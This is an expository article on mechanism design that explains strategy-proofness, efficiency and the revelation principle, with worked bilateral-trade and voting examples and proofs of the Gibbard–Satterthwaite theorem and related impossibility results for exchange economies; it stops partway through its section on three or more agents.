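# Why strategy-proof mechanisms cannot always be efficient: the Gibbard–Satterthwaite, Green–Laffont and Myerson–Satterthwaite theorems and what it costs to escape them

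## What are mechanisms, strategy-proofness and efficiency?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to reach a good joint decision when the decision depends on private information and the people who hold it may gain by misstating it. An auctioneer does not know what the bidders would pay, and a town council does not know how much each resident would value a new bridge. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey for that year's Nobel prize in economics, dates the subject to 1960, when Leonid Hurwicz described institutions as communication systems in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. In 1972 Hurwicz added the question of whether participants have any reason to send true messages.

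The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that don't involve chance and can select at least three outcomes. If agents may rank those outcomes in any order, honesty is always the best policy only under a dictatorship, where one fixed agent gets its favourite every time. The usual way to avoid this limit is to bring in money and assume that every agent values it at a constant rate, which economists call quasi-linear utility. Many more rules then reward honesty, but they cannot always be efficient if they must also balance their budget and keep everyone willing to take part. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves the best-known version of this result, for one seller and one buyer. The result holds even under the Bayesian notion of honesty, which requires only that telling the truth be best on average.

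### A seller, a buyer and a midway price

A seller owns an object that she values at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a buyer values it at 0.8. The seller and the buyer are the agents. An agent's type is its private information, which here is the value it puts on the object. In general, a type is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. An outcome in this example consists of a decision (trade or no trade) and a payment.

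A mechanism is a set of rules that determines a decision, and in some cases payments, from the agents' actions, such as sealed bids, votes or offers in a negotiation. In a direct mechanism, each agent's only action is to report a type, truthfully or not. With $n$ agents, a direct mechanism consists of a decision rule $f$ and payment rules $p_1, \dots, p_n$, where $p_i$ is the amount that agent $i$ pays (negative if it receives money).

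In a natural mechanism for the seller and the buyer, each reports a value. If the buyer's report is higher, the buyer gets the object at a price midway between the two reports. Otherwise the seller keeps it and no money changes hands. If the seller's true value is 0.2 and the buyer's is 0.8, and both report honestly, the price is 0.5 and each gains 0.3.

If the buyer reports 0.4 instead, the price falls to 0.3, his gain rises to 0.5, and the seller's falls to 0.1. The outcome is still efficient, because the object goes to the person who values it more and only the split of the money has changed. But halving his value can prevent a worthwhile trade when the true values are close. If the seller's value is 0.6 and the buyer's is 0.7, honest reports give a price of 0.65 and a small gain for both. If the buyer instead reports 0.35, his report is below the seller's 0.6 and they do not trade.

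Since the buyer cannot see the seller's value, he runs this risk every time he understates his own. It is still worth running. Suppose that the seller is honest and that her value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer with value 0.8 who reports $r$ (at most 1) then expects to gain

$$0.8\,r - 0.75\,r^2 .$$

The buyer earns 0.16 on average if he reports honestly ($r = 0.8$), 0.20 if he reports 0.4, and 0.213 if he makes the best report, about 0.53. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), a summary for the general public, explains why some shading is always profitable. An agent who misreports slightly loses only the trades that would have gained it almost nothing, and gets a better price in all the others. For the same reason, the seller is tempted to overstate.

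### What quasi-linear utility assumes

Subtracting a price from a value, as the sums above do, already relies on an assumption about money. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, start from a more general form, $u_{i,a}(z)$, the utility of agent $i$ when the decision is $a$ and the agent pays $z$. Their only substantial requirements are that paying more is always worse and that a large enough payment outweighs any decision. Utility is quasi-linear in the special case

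$$u_{i,a}(z) = v_i(a) - z ,$$

where $v_i(a)$ is the value of the decision to the agent. One unit of money then has the same worth to an agent whatever the decision, and however much it has already paid.

Quasi-linear utility is a strong assumption, and Ma and colleagues list familiar ways it fails, including budget constraints, risk aversion and wealth effects. A buyer who values the object at 0.8 but has only 0.45 in cash does not have quasi-linear utility. A buyer who would happily pay 0.5 if rich but hesitate if poor also lacks it.

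### Strategy-proof and Bayesian incentive compatible

A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting the truth is best for each agent whatever the others report. Much of the literature says "dominant-strategy incentive compatible" or just "truthful" for the same property. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, writes the condition for quasi-linear agents as follows. For every agent $i$, every true type $v_i$, every false report $v_i'$ and every list $v_{-i}$ of the other agents' reports,

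$$v_i\big(f(v_i, v_{-i})\big) - p_i(v_i, v_{-i}) \;\ge\; v_i\big(f(v_i', v_{-i})\big) - p_i(v_i', v_{-i}) .$$

A mechanism is not strategy-proof if anyone can gain by lying in even one case. The midway price fails in the first example, where the seller reports 0.2 and the buyer gains 0.3 by reporting honestly but 0.5 by falsely reporting 0.4.

A price fixed in advance at 0.5 is strategy-proof. Trade takes place if the seller reports at most 0.5 and the buyer at least 0.5, and neither report can change the price. A false report can only block a trade that would benefit the agent or cause one that would harm it. Agents can see this without knowing each other's values, which is the main attraction of strategy-proofness.

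Bayesian incentive compatibility asks for less. Each agent has beliefs about the others' types, in the form of a probability distribution, and the truth must be its best report on average, given those beliefs and given that the others are truthful. For the buyer, write $x(s,b)$ for the probability of trade when the reports are $s$ and $b$, and $p_B(s,b)$ for what he pays. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, state the condition as

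$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\,b\,x(s,b) - p_B(s,b)\,\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\,b\,x(s,b') - p_B(s,b')\,\big]$$

for every true value $b$ and every false report $b'$, where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over the seller's possible values. The seller faces a matching condition. The midway price fails this test too, since 0.16 is less than 0.20.

Every strategy-proof mechanism is also Bayesian incentive compatible, because if truthful reporting is a best choice whatever the others report, it is also a best choice on average over their reports. The converse is false. A proof that no Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism can achieve some goal therefore rules out every strategy-proof mechanism too.

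### Efficiency

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other feasible outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. If a seller values a good at 0.2 and a buyer values it at 0.8, "no trade" is not Pareto efficient, since a sale at 0.5 would leave both better off.

With quasi-linear utility, a decision is efficient exactly when it has the highest total value. If another decision had a higher total value, switching to it would let the winners compensate the losers in money and still come out ahead. A mechanism is ex post efficient if it picks an efficient decision for every possible combination of types, not merely on average. That is, $f(v)$ must maximise $\sum_i v_i(a)$ over all decisions $a$, for every list of types $v$.

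Ex post efficiency means that the seller and the buyer trade whenever $b > s$ and never when $b < s$. The gains from trade are $b - s$ when trade occurs and zero otherwise. The fixed price of 0.5 is strategy-proof but not ex post efficient. When $s = 0.6$ and $b = 0.7$, the seller refuses to sell, and a gain of 0.1 is lost.

### Taking part and balancing the budget

Nobody can force the seller to sell, so a trading mechanism must also be individually rational, which means that no agent expects to lose by taking part. The condition comes in two strengths, according to when the agent does the reckoning. Under the ex post version each agent ends up with at least what it would have had by staying away, for every combination of types. Taking that fallback as zero, the requirement is

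$$v_i(f(v)) - p_i(v) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } v .$$

In the interim version, an agent judges whether to take part when it knows its own type but not the others', so the left-hand side only has to be non-negative on average over the others' types. Myerson and Satterthwaite impose only this interim condition. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) studies strategy-proof trade and requires the left-hand side to be non-negative at every pair of values.

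A mechanism can be individually rational in the interim sense but not ex post. Suppose again that the seller's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so she agrees to sell at the fixed price of 0.5 half the time. Suppose also that a buyer who accepts the price now pays 0.25 whether or not she sells, instead of 0.5 only when she does. His average payment is the same, and with a value of 0.8 he still expects to gain 0.15, so the interim condition still holds. But half the time he pays 0.25 and gets nothing, which violates the ex post condition.

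A mechanism is strongly budget balanced if the payments sum to zero, $\sum_i p_i(v) = 0$, so that whatever one agent pays another receives. It is weakly budget balanced if it runs no deficit, $\sum_i p_i(v) \ge 0$. In the trading case, with $p_S$ for the amount the seller receives, these conditions become $p_B = p_S$ and $p_B \ge p_S$. Some authors, including Liu and colleagues, require weak balance only ex ante, meaning on average over all types. The altered fixed price is weakly balanced ex ante but not for every type profile. When trade occurs, the buyer pays 0.25 and the seller receives 0.5. When it does not, the buyer still pays 0.25, which no one receives.

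If a buyer pays 0.6 and the seller receives 0.4, the missing 0.2 is what Babaioff and colleagues call money burning. Weak budget balance allows this, but the two traders lose the money. A mechanism that gives the traders all the possible gains must therefore be strongly budget balanced, as Babaioff and colleagues point out.

### The revelation principle

Real buyers and sellers rarely hand each other a number and accept a formula. They make offers, wait, bluff and walk out. A theorem about direct mechanisms would be of little interest if it left all this untouched, and the result that closes the gap is the revelation principle. It states that for any equilibrium of any mechanism there is a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium and which produces the same outcome for every combination of types. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that nobody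 can gain by changing its own strategy alone.)

The proof starts from an equilibrium of the original game, in which an agent of type $t$ takes the action $m(t)$. It then constructs a direct mechanism that asks each agent for its type, works out $m(t)$ on the agent's behalf, and applies the rules of the original game to those actions. Reporting a false type $t'$ has the same effect as playing $m(t')$ in the original game. In equilibrium an agent of type $t$ could not gain by playing $m(t')$, so it cannot gain by reporting $t'$. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) summarizes this last step as "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

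The midway price illustrates the construction. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already solved the game for values that are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Myerson and Satterthwaite report that there is an equilibrium in which a seller with value $s$ asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}s + \tfrac{1}{4}$ and a buyer with value $b$ bids $\tfrac{2}{3}b + \tfrac{1}{12}$ (at least over the range of values where they have some chance of trading). A seller with value 0.2 asks for 0.383 and a buyer with value 0.8 bids 0.617, so they still trade at 0.5. A seller with value 0.6 asks for 0.65 and a buyer with value 0.7 bids 0.55, so they don't trade. In general, the object changes hands only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter.

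The equivalent direct mechanism asks for the two values, arranges a trade if $b \ge s + \tfrac{1}{4}$, and sets the price at $(s + b + \tfrac{1}{2})/3$. Each trader now does best by telling the truth if the other does. Against an honest seller, the buyer with value 0.8 expects a gain of about 0.15 if he tells the truth and about 0.07 if he claims 0.4, because the formula already includes the shading and a lie would shade the bid twice. The mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible but not strategy-proof, because if this buyer knew that the seller's value was 0.2, he would report 0.45 and pay 0.383 instead of 0.5.

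Because of the revelation principle, an impossibility proof for direct mechanisms also covers indirect ones. Suppose some bargaining procedure had an equilibrium in which trade took place exactly when the buyer valued the object more than the seller did, with no subsidy and everyone willing to take part. Its direct copy would have the same properties and would also be Bayesian incentive compatible. So if no such direct mechanism exists, no bargaining procedure, however elaborate, has such an equilibrium. Nisan proves the corresponding statement for dominant strategies, where the direct copy is strategy-proof and the agents' payments are the same as in the original.

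The principle is less useful for designing mechanisms, because it guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium of the direct mechanism, and there may be others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey cites work by Leininger, Linhart and Radner, who found infinitely many equilibria in the midway-price game, some as good as any mechanism can achieve and some with no gains from trade at all. This is a serious worry for a designer, since the agents may settle on a bad equilibrium. But having several equilibria does not get around an impossibility theorem, which rules out the good outcome in every equilibrium.

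## Why does strategy-proofness lead to dictatorship when preferences are unrestricted?

Nine people must choose one of three outcomes, A, B or C, and no money changes hands. Four of them rank A first, B second and C last. Three rank them B, C, A, and the other two rank them C, B, A. Under plurality rule, each person votes for one outcome and the outcome with the most votes wins. If everyone votes honestly, A wins with four votes, against three for B and two for C. If both of C's supporters vote for B instead, B wins five to four, which they prefer because A is their last choice.

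Strategy-proofness concerns lies by one agent at a time, and if only one of these two switches, A and B tie at four votes each. Plurality is still not strategy-proof, whichever way a fixed rule breaks the tie. If ties go to B, the single switch makes B win. If ties go to A, consider a group with four supporters of A, four of B and one of C, who prefers B to A. A wins if everyone votes honestly, but C's supporter can make B win by voting for B.

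### The theorem

The philosopher Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Satterthwaite (1974), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* (journal version 1975), independently showed that changing the voting rule does not solve the problem. Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, gives a compact version of the result. Let $X$ be a finite set of at least three outcomes, and let $f$ be a rule that picks one outcome from $X$ for every possible list of rankings without ties, one ranking from each agent. If $f$ is strategy-proof and picks each outcome in $X$ for at least one list, then $f$ is dictatorial.

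The condition that $f$ can pick every outcome is much weaker than efficiency. A Pareto efficient rule meets it because it must pick whatever everyone ranks first, but some terrible rules meet it too. One such rule goes through the outcomes in alphabetical order and picks the first one that somebody ranks last, so if everyone ranks C last, it picks C. Because the theorem covers even this rule, a designer cannot get honesty just by giving up efficiency.

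If the designer insists on strategy-proofness, the agents other than the dictator lose any say in the outcome. The outcome is still Pareto efficient when rankings have no ties, because any other would be worse for the dictator. Dictatorship conflicts with efficiency only once money and quasi-linear utility are introduced, because the dictator's favourite outcome may then not have the highest total value.

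Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, restates the theorem to cover ballots that include outcomes with no chance of winning and agents who are indifferent between outcomes. Any deterministic rule based on rankings either is open to manipulation, or guarantees one agent its first choice among the possible outcomes, or has at most two possible outcomes. The other agents can still have a little influence when the dictator is indifferent. In a serial dictatorship, a second agent chooses among the outcomes that tie for first place in the dictator's ranking, and nobody can gain by lying.

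Gibbard's 1973 theorem also applies beyond voting, to every "game form". This is his term for a mechanism, a game without utilities attached to the outcomes. If a mechanism involves no chance and gives every agent a dominant strategy whatever that agent's preferences, it is trivial in the same sense. This is unsurprising given the revelation principle, because the direct version of such a mechanism would be a strategy-proof rule.

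### The proof

Reny's proof begins by deriving a property called monotonicity. Suppose $f$ picks $a$, and some agents then change their rankings, but none of them moves an outcome from below $a$ to above it. If $f$ is monotonic, it still picks $a$.

To see that strategy-proofness implies this, suppose one agent changes its ranking from $R$ to $R'$ in the permitted way and the choice moves from $a$ to another outcome $b$. An agent whose true ranking is $R$ must not gain by reporting $R'$, so $R$ ranks $a$ above $b$, and because the change is a permitted one, so does $R'$. But then an agent whose true ranking is $R'$ gets $b$ by reporting honestly and could get $a$, which it prefers, by reporting $R$. This contradicts strategy-proofness, so the choice cannot have moved. If several agents change their rankings, the same argument applies to them one at a time.

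Plurality rule violates monotonicity in the opening example. When the two agents with the ranking C, B, A change it to B, C, A, A stays at the bottom of both rankings, but the winner changes from A to B.

Monotonicity and the condition that $f$ can pick every outcome imply unanimity, meaning that $f$ picks $a$ whenever everyone ranks $a$ first. Because $f$ can pick every outcome, some list of rankings leads to $a$. By monotonicity, moving $a$ to the top of every ranking and then reordering the outcomes below it in any way does not change the choice.

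It remains to find the dictator. We start with everyone ranking $a$ first and $b$ last, so $f$ picks $a$. We then go through the agents in order, raising $b$ one place at a time to the top of each ranking. Swapping two neighbours does not affect the position of any third outcome, so the choice can change only when $b$ passes $a$ in someone's ranking, and then only to $b$. Once $b$ is at the top of every ranking, $f$ picks $b$ by unanimity, so the choice must change from $a$ to $b$ at some agent $k$.

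The table shows what $f$ selects for six lists of rankings of three outcomes, with each ranking written from best to worst. If there are more than three outcomes, the extra ones can be placed next to $c$ in every ranking.

| List | Agents before $k$ | Agent $k$ | Agents after $k$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $b, a, c$ | $a, b, c$ | $a, c, b$ | $a$ |
| 2 | $b, a, c$ | $b, a, c$ | $a, c, b$ | $b$ |
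| 3 | $b, c, a$ | $b, a, c$ | $c, a, b$ | $b$ |
| 4 | $b, c, a$ | $a, b, c$ | $c, a, b$ | $a$ |
| 5 | $c, b, a$ | $a, c, b$ | $c, a, b$ | $a$ |
| 6 | $c, b, a$ | $a, c, b$ | $c, b, a$ | $a$ |

Lists 1 and 2 give the rankings just before and just after the flip. In list 3, everyone except $k$ has lowered $a$. Outcome $b$ has not fallen relative to any other outcome, so the choice is still $b$.

List 4 differs from list 3 only because $k$ has swapped $a$ and $b$, so the choice in list 4 is $a$ or $b$. If it were $b$, monotonicity would make $b$ the choice in list 1 too, since $b$ has the same standing in both lists. But the choice in list 1 is $a$, so the choice in list 4 is also $a$.

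To get list 5, some agents swap $b$ and $c$. This doesn't change how any agent ranks $a$ against the other options, so the choice remains $a$. In list 6 the agents after $k$ have swapped $a$ and $b$, so the choice must again be $a$ or $b$. But everyone now ranks $c$ above $b$. If $f$ picked $b$, it would still pick $b$ after every agent moved $c$ to the top, which would violate unanimity. So $f$ picks $a$.

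So in list 6, $f$ picks $a$ even though everyone but $k$ ranks it last. We can get from list 6 to any list in which $k$ ranks $a$ first without lowering $a$ in anyone's ranking, so $f$ picks $a$ whenever $k$ ranks it first. The same reasoning gives every other outcome a dictator in this sense. These dictators must all be the same agent, because if two different agents dictated two different outcomes, each could rank its own outcome first, and $f$ would have to pick both.

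Gibbard's original proof was less direct and relied on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about merging individual rankings into one collective ranking. Arrow required the collective ranking to follow unanimous preferences, and to order any two outcomes only according to how the individuals order those two. With three or more outcomes, only a dictatorship meets both requirements. Reny's argument, with small changes, also proves Arrow's theorem. *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (Nipkow, 2009) derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's in a computer-checked proof.

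### Only two outcomes

The last steps of the proof need a third outcome $c$, and the conclusion is false with only two outcomes. A majority vote between two outcomes is strategy-proof, because a false vote can only change the result from the outcome the voter prefers to the other one.

A majority vote between two options is strategy-proof, but a group with three options must first cut them down to two. If it does this by voting, agents can again gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, suppose three agents rank the options, from best to worst, as A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B. They vote between A and B, and the winner faces C. With honest ballots, A beats B and then loses to C, the first agent's last choice. If that agent instead ranks B above A on its ballot, B beats A and then C, and the agent gets its second choice. Each vote would be strategy-proof on its own, but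 the sequence has three possible outcomes and can be manipulated.

### Letting chance decide

Suppose the rankings determine a probability for each outcome, and a lottery then picks the winner. Agents must then compare lotteries, and Gibbard (1977) assumes they do so by expected utility. The rule is strategy-proof only if no agent can raise its expected utility by lying, for any utility function that fits its ranking.

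Some lottery rules are strategy-proof. For example, a rule can draw one ballot at random and pick the outcome at the top of it, or draw two outcomes at random and hold a majority vote between them. Gibbard called these examples unattractive, and he proved that no strategy-proof lottery rule is much better, because every such rule is a random mixture of rules, each of which either depends on only one agent's ballot or can pick only two outcomes.

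Much of the result depends on the fact that when an agent swaps two neighbouring outcomes in its ranking, a strategy-proof mechanism can change only the probabilities of those two outcomes. Otherwise the total probability of some group of outcomes at the top of the ranking would change. An agent that valued everything in that group at nearly 1 and everything below it at nearly 0 would then gain by reporting one of the two rankings when the other was true.

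If there are at least three outcomes and the lottery must also never pick one that is worse for everyone than some other outcome, only random dictatorship remains. Each agent has a fixed probability of being the dictator, regardless of the ballots. Drawing a ballot from the hat gives every agent the same probability, so it treats everyone alike, which no ordinary dictatorship does.

Random dictatorship can still be badly inefficient before the draw takes place. Suppose two agents each have an even chance of dictating. One values $x$, $y$ and $z$ at 1, 0.6 and 0, and the other at 0, 0.6 and 1. The lottery picks $x$ or $z$ and gives each agent an expected utility of 0.5, whereas choosing $y$ for certain would give each 0.6. Gibbard showed that every random dictatorship with more than one possible dictator has this defect for some utilities, so a random dictatorship that always avoids it has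 only one possible dictator. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a more extreme example, in which 1,000 voters have different favourites but share the same second choice. Random dictatorship never picks that second choice. If each voter values its favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.99 and everything else at 0, drawing the dictator with equal probabilities gives each voter an expected utility of 0.001, compared with 0.99 from the shared second choice.

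Asking agents for utilities instead of rankings does not remove the problem, although part of the trouble seems to be that a ranking omits how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. The local argument about swapping neighbours does not cover rules that use utilities, since a change in one reported number might shift every probability. But Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that with three or more outcomes, any strategy-proof rule that uses reported utilities and picks an outcome for certain when everyone likes it best is a random dictatorship. Dutta and colleagues gave a simpler proof and found a small exception. Other rules become possible if any two outcomes that an agent does not value equally must differ by some minimum amount of utility. As that minimum shrinks to zero, those rules converge to random dictatorship wherever they converge.

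Lotteries also fall short when each agent receives one object and cares only about that object. Mennle and Seuken (2016) report in *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem* that, with four or more agents, no lottery can at once be strategy-proof, treat agents with equal rankings equally, and leave no reallocation of probabilities that would help some agents and harm none.

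### Restricting the rankings

The theorem assumes that $f$ is strategy-proof for every possible list of rankings, and the proof used all six rankings of three outcomes. If the designer knows that some rankings never occur, the proof can fail.

The best-known case is a choice along a line, such as a tax rate or a quantity. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) calls rankings single-peaked if each agent has one favourite point, the peak, and prefers whichever of any two points on the same side of the peak is closer to it. Agents may rank points on opposite sides of the peak in any order.

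Suppose five councillors set a library's weekly opening hours, and their peaks are 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40. The median rule picks the middle peak, 20. The councillor who wants 30 hours cannot raise the result, because any report above 20 leaves the median at 20 and any report below 20 lowers it. Similarly, the councillor who wants 10 cannot lower it. Averaging the peaks would not be strategy-proof. The average of the honest reports is 23, and the councillor who wants 30 could get exactly that by reporting 65.

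Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of agents, the median peak also beats every other point in a majority vote. The nine people at the start of this section have single-peaked rankings if the outcomes are ordered A, B, C. The median of their nine favourites is B, so the median rule picks B straight away, and C's supporters gain nothing by lying. No order makes the rankings single-peaked for the three agents whose sequence of votes went wrong, because each outcome is somebody's last choice, and the middle outcome can never be anybody's last choice when rankings are single-peaked.

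Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the rules of this type that are strategy-proof, Pareto efficient and treat the agents alike. With $n$ agents, each such rule takes the median of the $n$ peaks and $n - 1$ fixed ballots, which the designer chooses in advance. These ballots are commonly called phantom voters, as in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021). The library case has four of them. Two at zero and two at the maximum give the ordinary median of the councillors' peaks. Four at 25 hours make 25 a status quo that changes only if all five councillors want to move in the same direction, and then only to the peak closest to 25. Moulin considered only rules that ask for peaks, but Weymark showed that every strategy-proof and Pareto efficient rule for single-peaked rankings depends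 only on the peaks.

This escape works only under narrow conditions. Suppose a councillor thinks a half-open library wastes money, so she wants 40 hours but would otherwise prefer as few as possible. She can report 10 and lower the median from 20 to 15, which she likes better. Moulin noted that extending the idea from a line to two dimensions is harder. Many other restrictions on preferences do not prevent dictatorship. Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, kept only those lists of rankings in which no outcome is better for everyone than another. This removes every case in which everyone has the same first choice, which the proof above relied on, but a strategy-proof rule with at least three possible outcomes is still dictatorial. Ma and colleagues list several other restricted families of rankings to which others have extended the theorem.

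The median rule also doesn't account for the strength of people's preferences. Three councillors who mildly prefer short hours outvote two who strongly prefer long ones.

### Why payments alone are not enough

Allowing payments does not by itself escape the theorem, although money looks like the natural way to express strength of preference. If a rule can collect and hand out payments, an outcome is a decision together with what each agent pays. The proof did not depend on what the outcomes were, so if agents may rank these combinations in any order, the theorem applies to them just as it does to A, B and C.

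Adding payments can even make dictatorship harder to avoid. A council deciding only whether to build a bridge has two possible outcomes, and majority voting is strategy-proof. If the council can also charge each of two residents either nothing or 10, there are eight possible outcomes. If residents can rank these eight in any order, a strategy-proof rule that can reach three or more of them must be a dictatorship.

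Real people do not rank such combinations in every possible order. Hardly anyone would rather pay 10 for the bridge than get it free, and most people care little what their neighbours pay. But these restrictions are not enough to avoid dictatorship when there are three or more possible decisions. If utility may take any form in which paying more is worse, every mechanism that Ma and colleagues call "reasonable" lets one agent choose from a fixed list of prices.

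Quasi-linear utility rules out far more. A resident who prefers the bridge at a price of 30 to no bridge at a price of 0 must also prefer the bridge at 40 to no bridge at 10, and the same holds whenever both prices change by the same amount. This assumption, together with the payments, takes a problem outside the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, as the lecture notes *Mechanisms with Payments* explain. One number for each decision then fixes an agent's whole ranking of combinations of decision and payment, and because the numbers are in units of money, a rule can add them up across agents.

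## Is trade in ordinary goods any easier?

Quasi-linear utility is a special assumption about money, and economists often start from milder assumptions about goods. In an exchange economy, agents share out fixed quantities of divisible goods, such as bread and wine. Each agent wants more of every good and cares only about its own bundle, the quantities it ends up with. An outcome, which economists call an allocation, lists every agent's bundle.

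These assumptions exclude most of the rankings that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem relies on. Reny's proof requires that any outcome can be moved to the top of any agent's ranking, but here no agent ranks an allocation that leaves it with nothing above one that gives it something. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly, which leaves open whether a rule can be strategy-proof, efficient and not dictatorial.

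### A market that rewards a false report

Suppose agent 1 owns one unit of good $x$ and agent 2 owns one unit of good $y$. Agent $i$ has the Cobb–Douglas utility function $x^{a_i} y^{1-a_i}$, where $a_i$ lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about $x$, and is private. In a natural mechanism, both agents report their values of $a_i$ and then trade at the price that would clear the market given those reports.

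An agent with this utility function always wants to spend a share $a$ of its wealth on $x$. Let $p$ be the price of $x$ in units of $y$. Agent 1's wealth is $p$, so it keeps $a_1$ units of $x$. Agent 2's wealth is 1, so it buys $a_2/p$ units. These amounts must add up to one unit, which gives

$$p = \frac{a_2}{1-a_1} .$$

Agent 1 sells $1-a_1$ units at this price and receives $a_2$ units of $y$. It ends up with the bundle $(a_1, a_2)$, and agent 2 gets the rest.

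The table shows what happens when both true values are 0.5.

| Reports $(a_1, a_2)$ | Price of $x$ | Agent 1's bundle | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's bundle | Agent 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 |
| 0.8, 0.5 | 2.5 | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.63 | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.32 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.40 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.40 |

Agent 1 behaves like a monopolist when it reports 0.8. It sells less than half as much $x$ as before, but the price rises so far that it still gets 0.5 units of $y$. The outcome is no longer efficient, because if agent 1 traded another 0.15 units of $x$ for 0.15 units of $y$, both agents' utilities would rise, to 0.65 and 0.35.

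Agent 2 can gain in the same way by reporting 0.2. If both lie, both do worse than if both had been honest, but each is still better off lying whatever the other reports, because a higher $a_1$ always brings agent 1 more $x$ and no less $y$. Barberà and Jackson (1995) point out in *Strategy-Proof Exchange* that market-clearing rules in general have this problem.

### Two agents

Hurwicz's 1972 paper, which raised the question of honest messages, also contains the first impossibility theorem for trade. *Inefficiency of strategy-proof rules for pure exchange economies* (Serizawa, 2002) states that with two agents and two goods, no rule is strategy-proof, Pareto efficient and individually rational if the agents may have a sufficiently wide range of classical preferences. Preferences are classical if they are continuous, more is always better, and a mixture of two equally good bundles is better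 than either. A rule is individually rational if each agent does at least as well as it would by keeping its initial goods.

Hurwicz's theorem does not cover cases where nobody has a prior claim to the goods, as when two heirs divide an estate. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin showed in 1979 that every efficient and strategy-proof rule for two agents is dictatorial when their preferences may be discontinuous (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2014, *Strategy proofness and Pareto efficiency in quasilinear exchange economies*). Lin Zhou settled the question in 1991 by proving the same for classical preferences. A dictator in an exchange economy always receives all the goods. Hurwicz's result therefore follows for classical preferences, since the other agent would rather have kept its own goods.

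Knowing more about the agents' preferences does not always help the designer. Schummer (1997), in *Strategy-proof Allocation for Restricted Economic Domains*, studied two much smaller families of preferences, again with two agents, and showed that only dictatorial rules are efficient and strategy-proof in either family. In the first, preferences are homothetic, which means that doubling or halving two bundles never changes which one the agent prefers. In the second, they are linear, which means that the agent will always swap one good for another at the same rate, however much of each it has. The result carries over to larger families of monotonic preferences that contain all the homothetic or all the linear ones. Goswami and colleagues also cite a 2008 proof by Hashimoto for Cobb–Douglas preferences alone. So no redesign of the market in the example could make it strategy-proof and efficient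 without giving everything to one agent.

The proof for linear preferences and two goods is short. Suppose there are two agents and one unit of each good, and agent $i$ values a bundle at $r_i x + y$, where the rate $r_i$ is the number of units of $y$ it would give up for one unit of $x$.

If $r_1 > r_2$, an efficient rule cannot leave agent 1 with some $y$ and agent 2 with some $x$, because both would gain by swapping. Agent 1 must therefore have either no $y$ or the whole unit of $x$. Of any two such bundles, one contains more of some good and no less of the other, so agent 1 prefers it whatever agent 1's rate is. Strategy-proofness thus requires all of agent 1's reports above $r_2$ to give the same allocation, since otherwise agent 1 would always choose the report that led to the largest bundle. The same argument applies to agent 2's reports below $r_1$. We can get from any pair with $r_1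 > r_2$ to any other by changing one agent's rate at a time while keeping $r_1 > r_2$, so the rule must pick a single allocation $A$ for all such pairs. Likewise, it must pick a single allocation $B$ whenever $r_1 < r_2$.

Now suppose both agents have the same rate $r$. Agent 1 could bring about $A$ by reporting a slightly higher rate and $B$ by reporting a slightly lower one, and agent 2 could do the same with the opposite lies. The honest outcome must be worth at least as much to each agent as either $A$ or $B$. But the two agents' bundles are worth $r + 1$ in total, so a gain for one agent would be a loss for the other. Therefore $A$, $B$ and the honest outcome must all be worth the same to agent 1.

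This is true for every $r$, and two bundles worth the same at every rate are identical, so agent 1 gets the same bundle in $A$ and $B$. That bundle has either no $y$ or all the $x$, because of $A$, and either no $x$ or all the $y$, because of $B$. It must therefore contain nothing or everything, so one agent always gets everything.

The last step needs only two values of $r$ at which an agent can lie in both directions, so, as Schummer notes, the theorem holds even if there are just four possible rates. With three rates, it can fail. Suppose the possible rates are ½, 1 and 2, and the rule gives agent 1 all the $x$ and agent 2 all the $y$, unless $r_1 < r_2$, when it does the opposite. An agent prefers the other allocation only when both agents have the same extreme rate and it gets the good it values less. That agent could change the outcome only by reporting a still more extreme rate, and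 there isn't one. If ¼ became a possible rate, the rule would no longer be strategy-proof, because when both agents have a rate of ½, agent 1 could report ¼ and get $y$ instead of $x$.

### More than two agents

Dictatorship is no longer the only possibility with three agents. In 1981, Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein described an alternative in which one agent always receives nothing, and its reported preferences determine which of the other two receives everything. The first agent has no reason to lie, and the other two cannot influence the result. The outcome is efficient because any change would hurt the agent who has everything.

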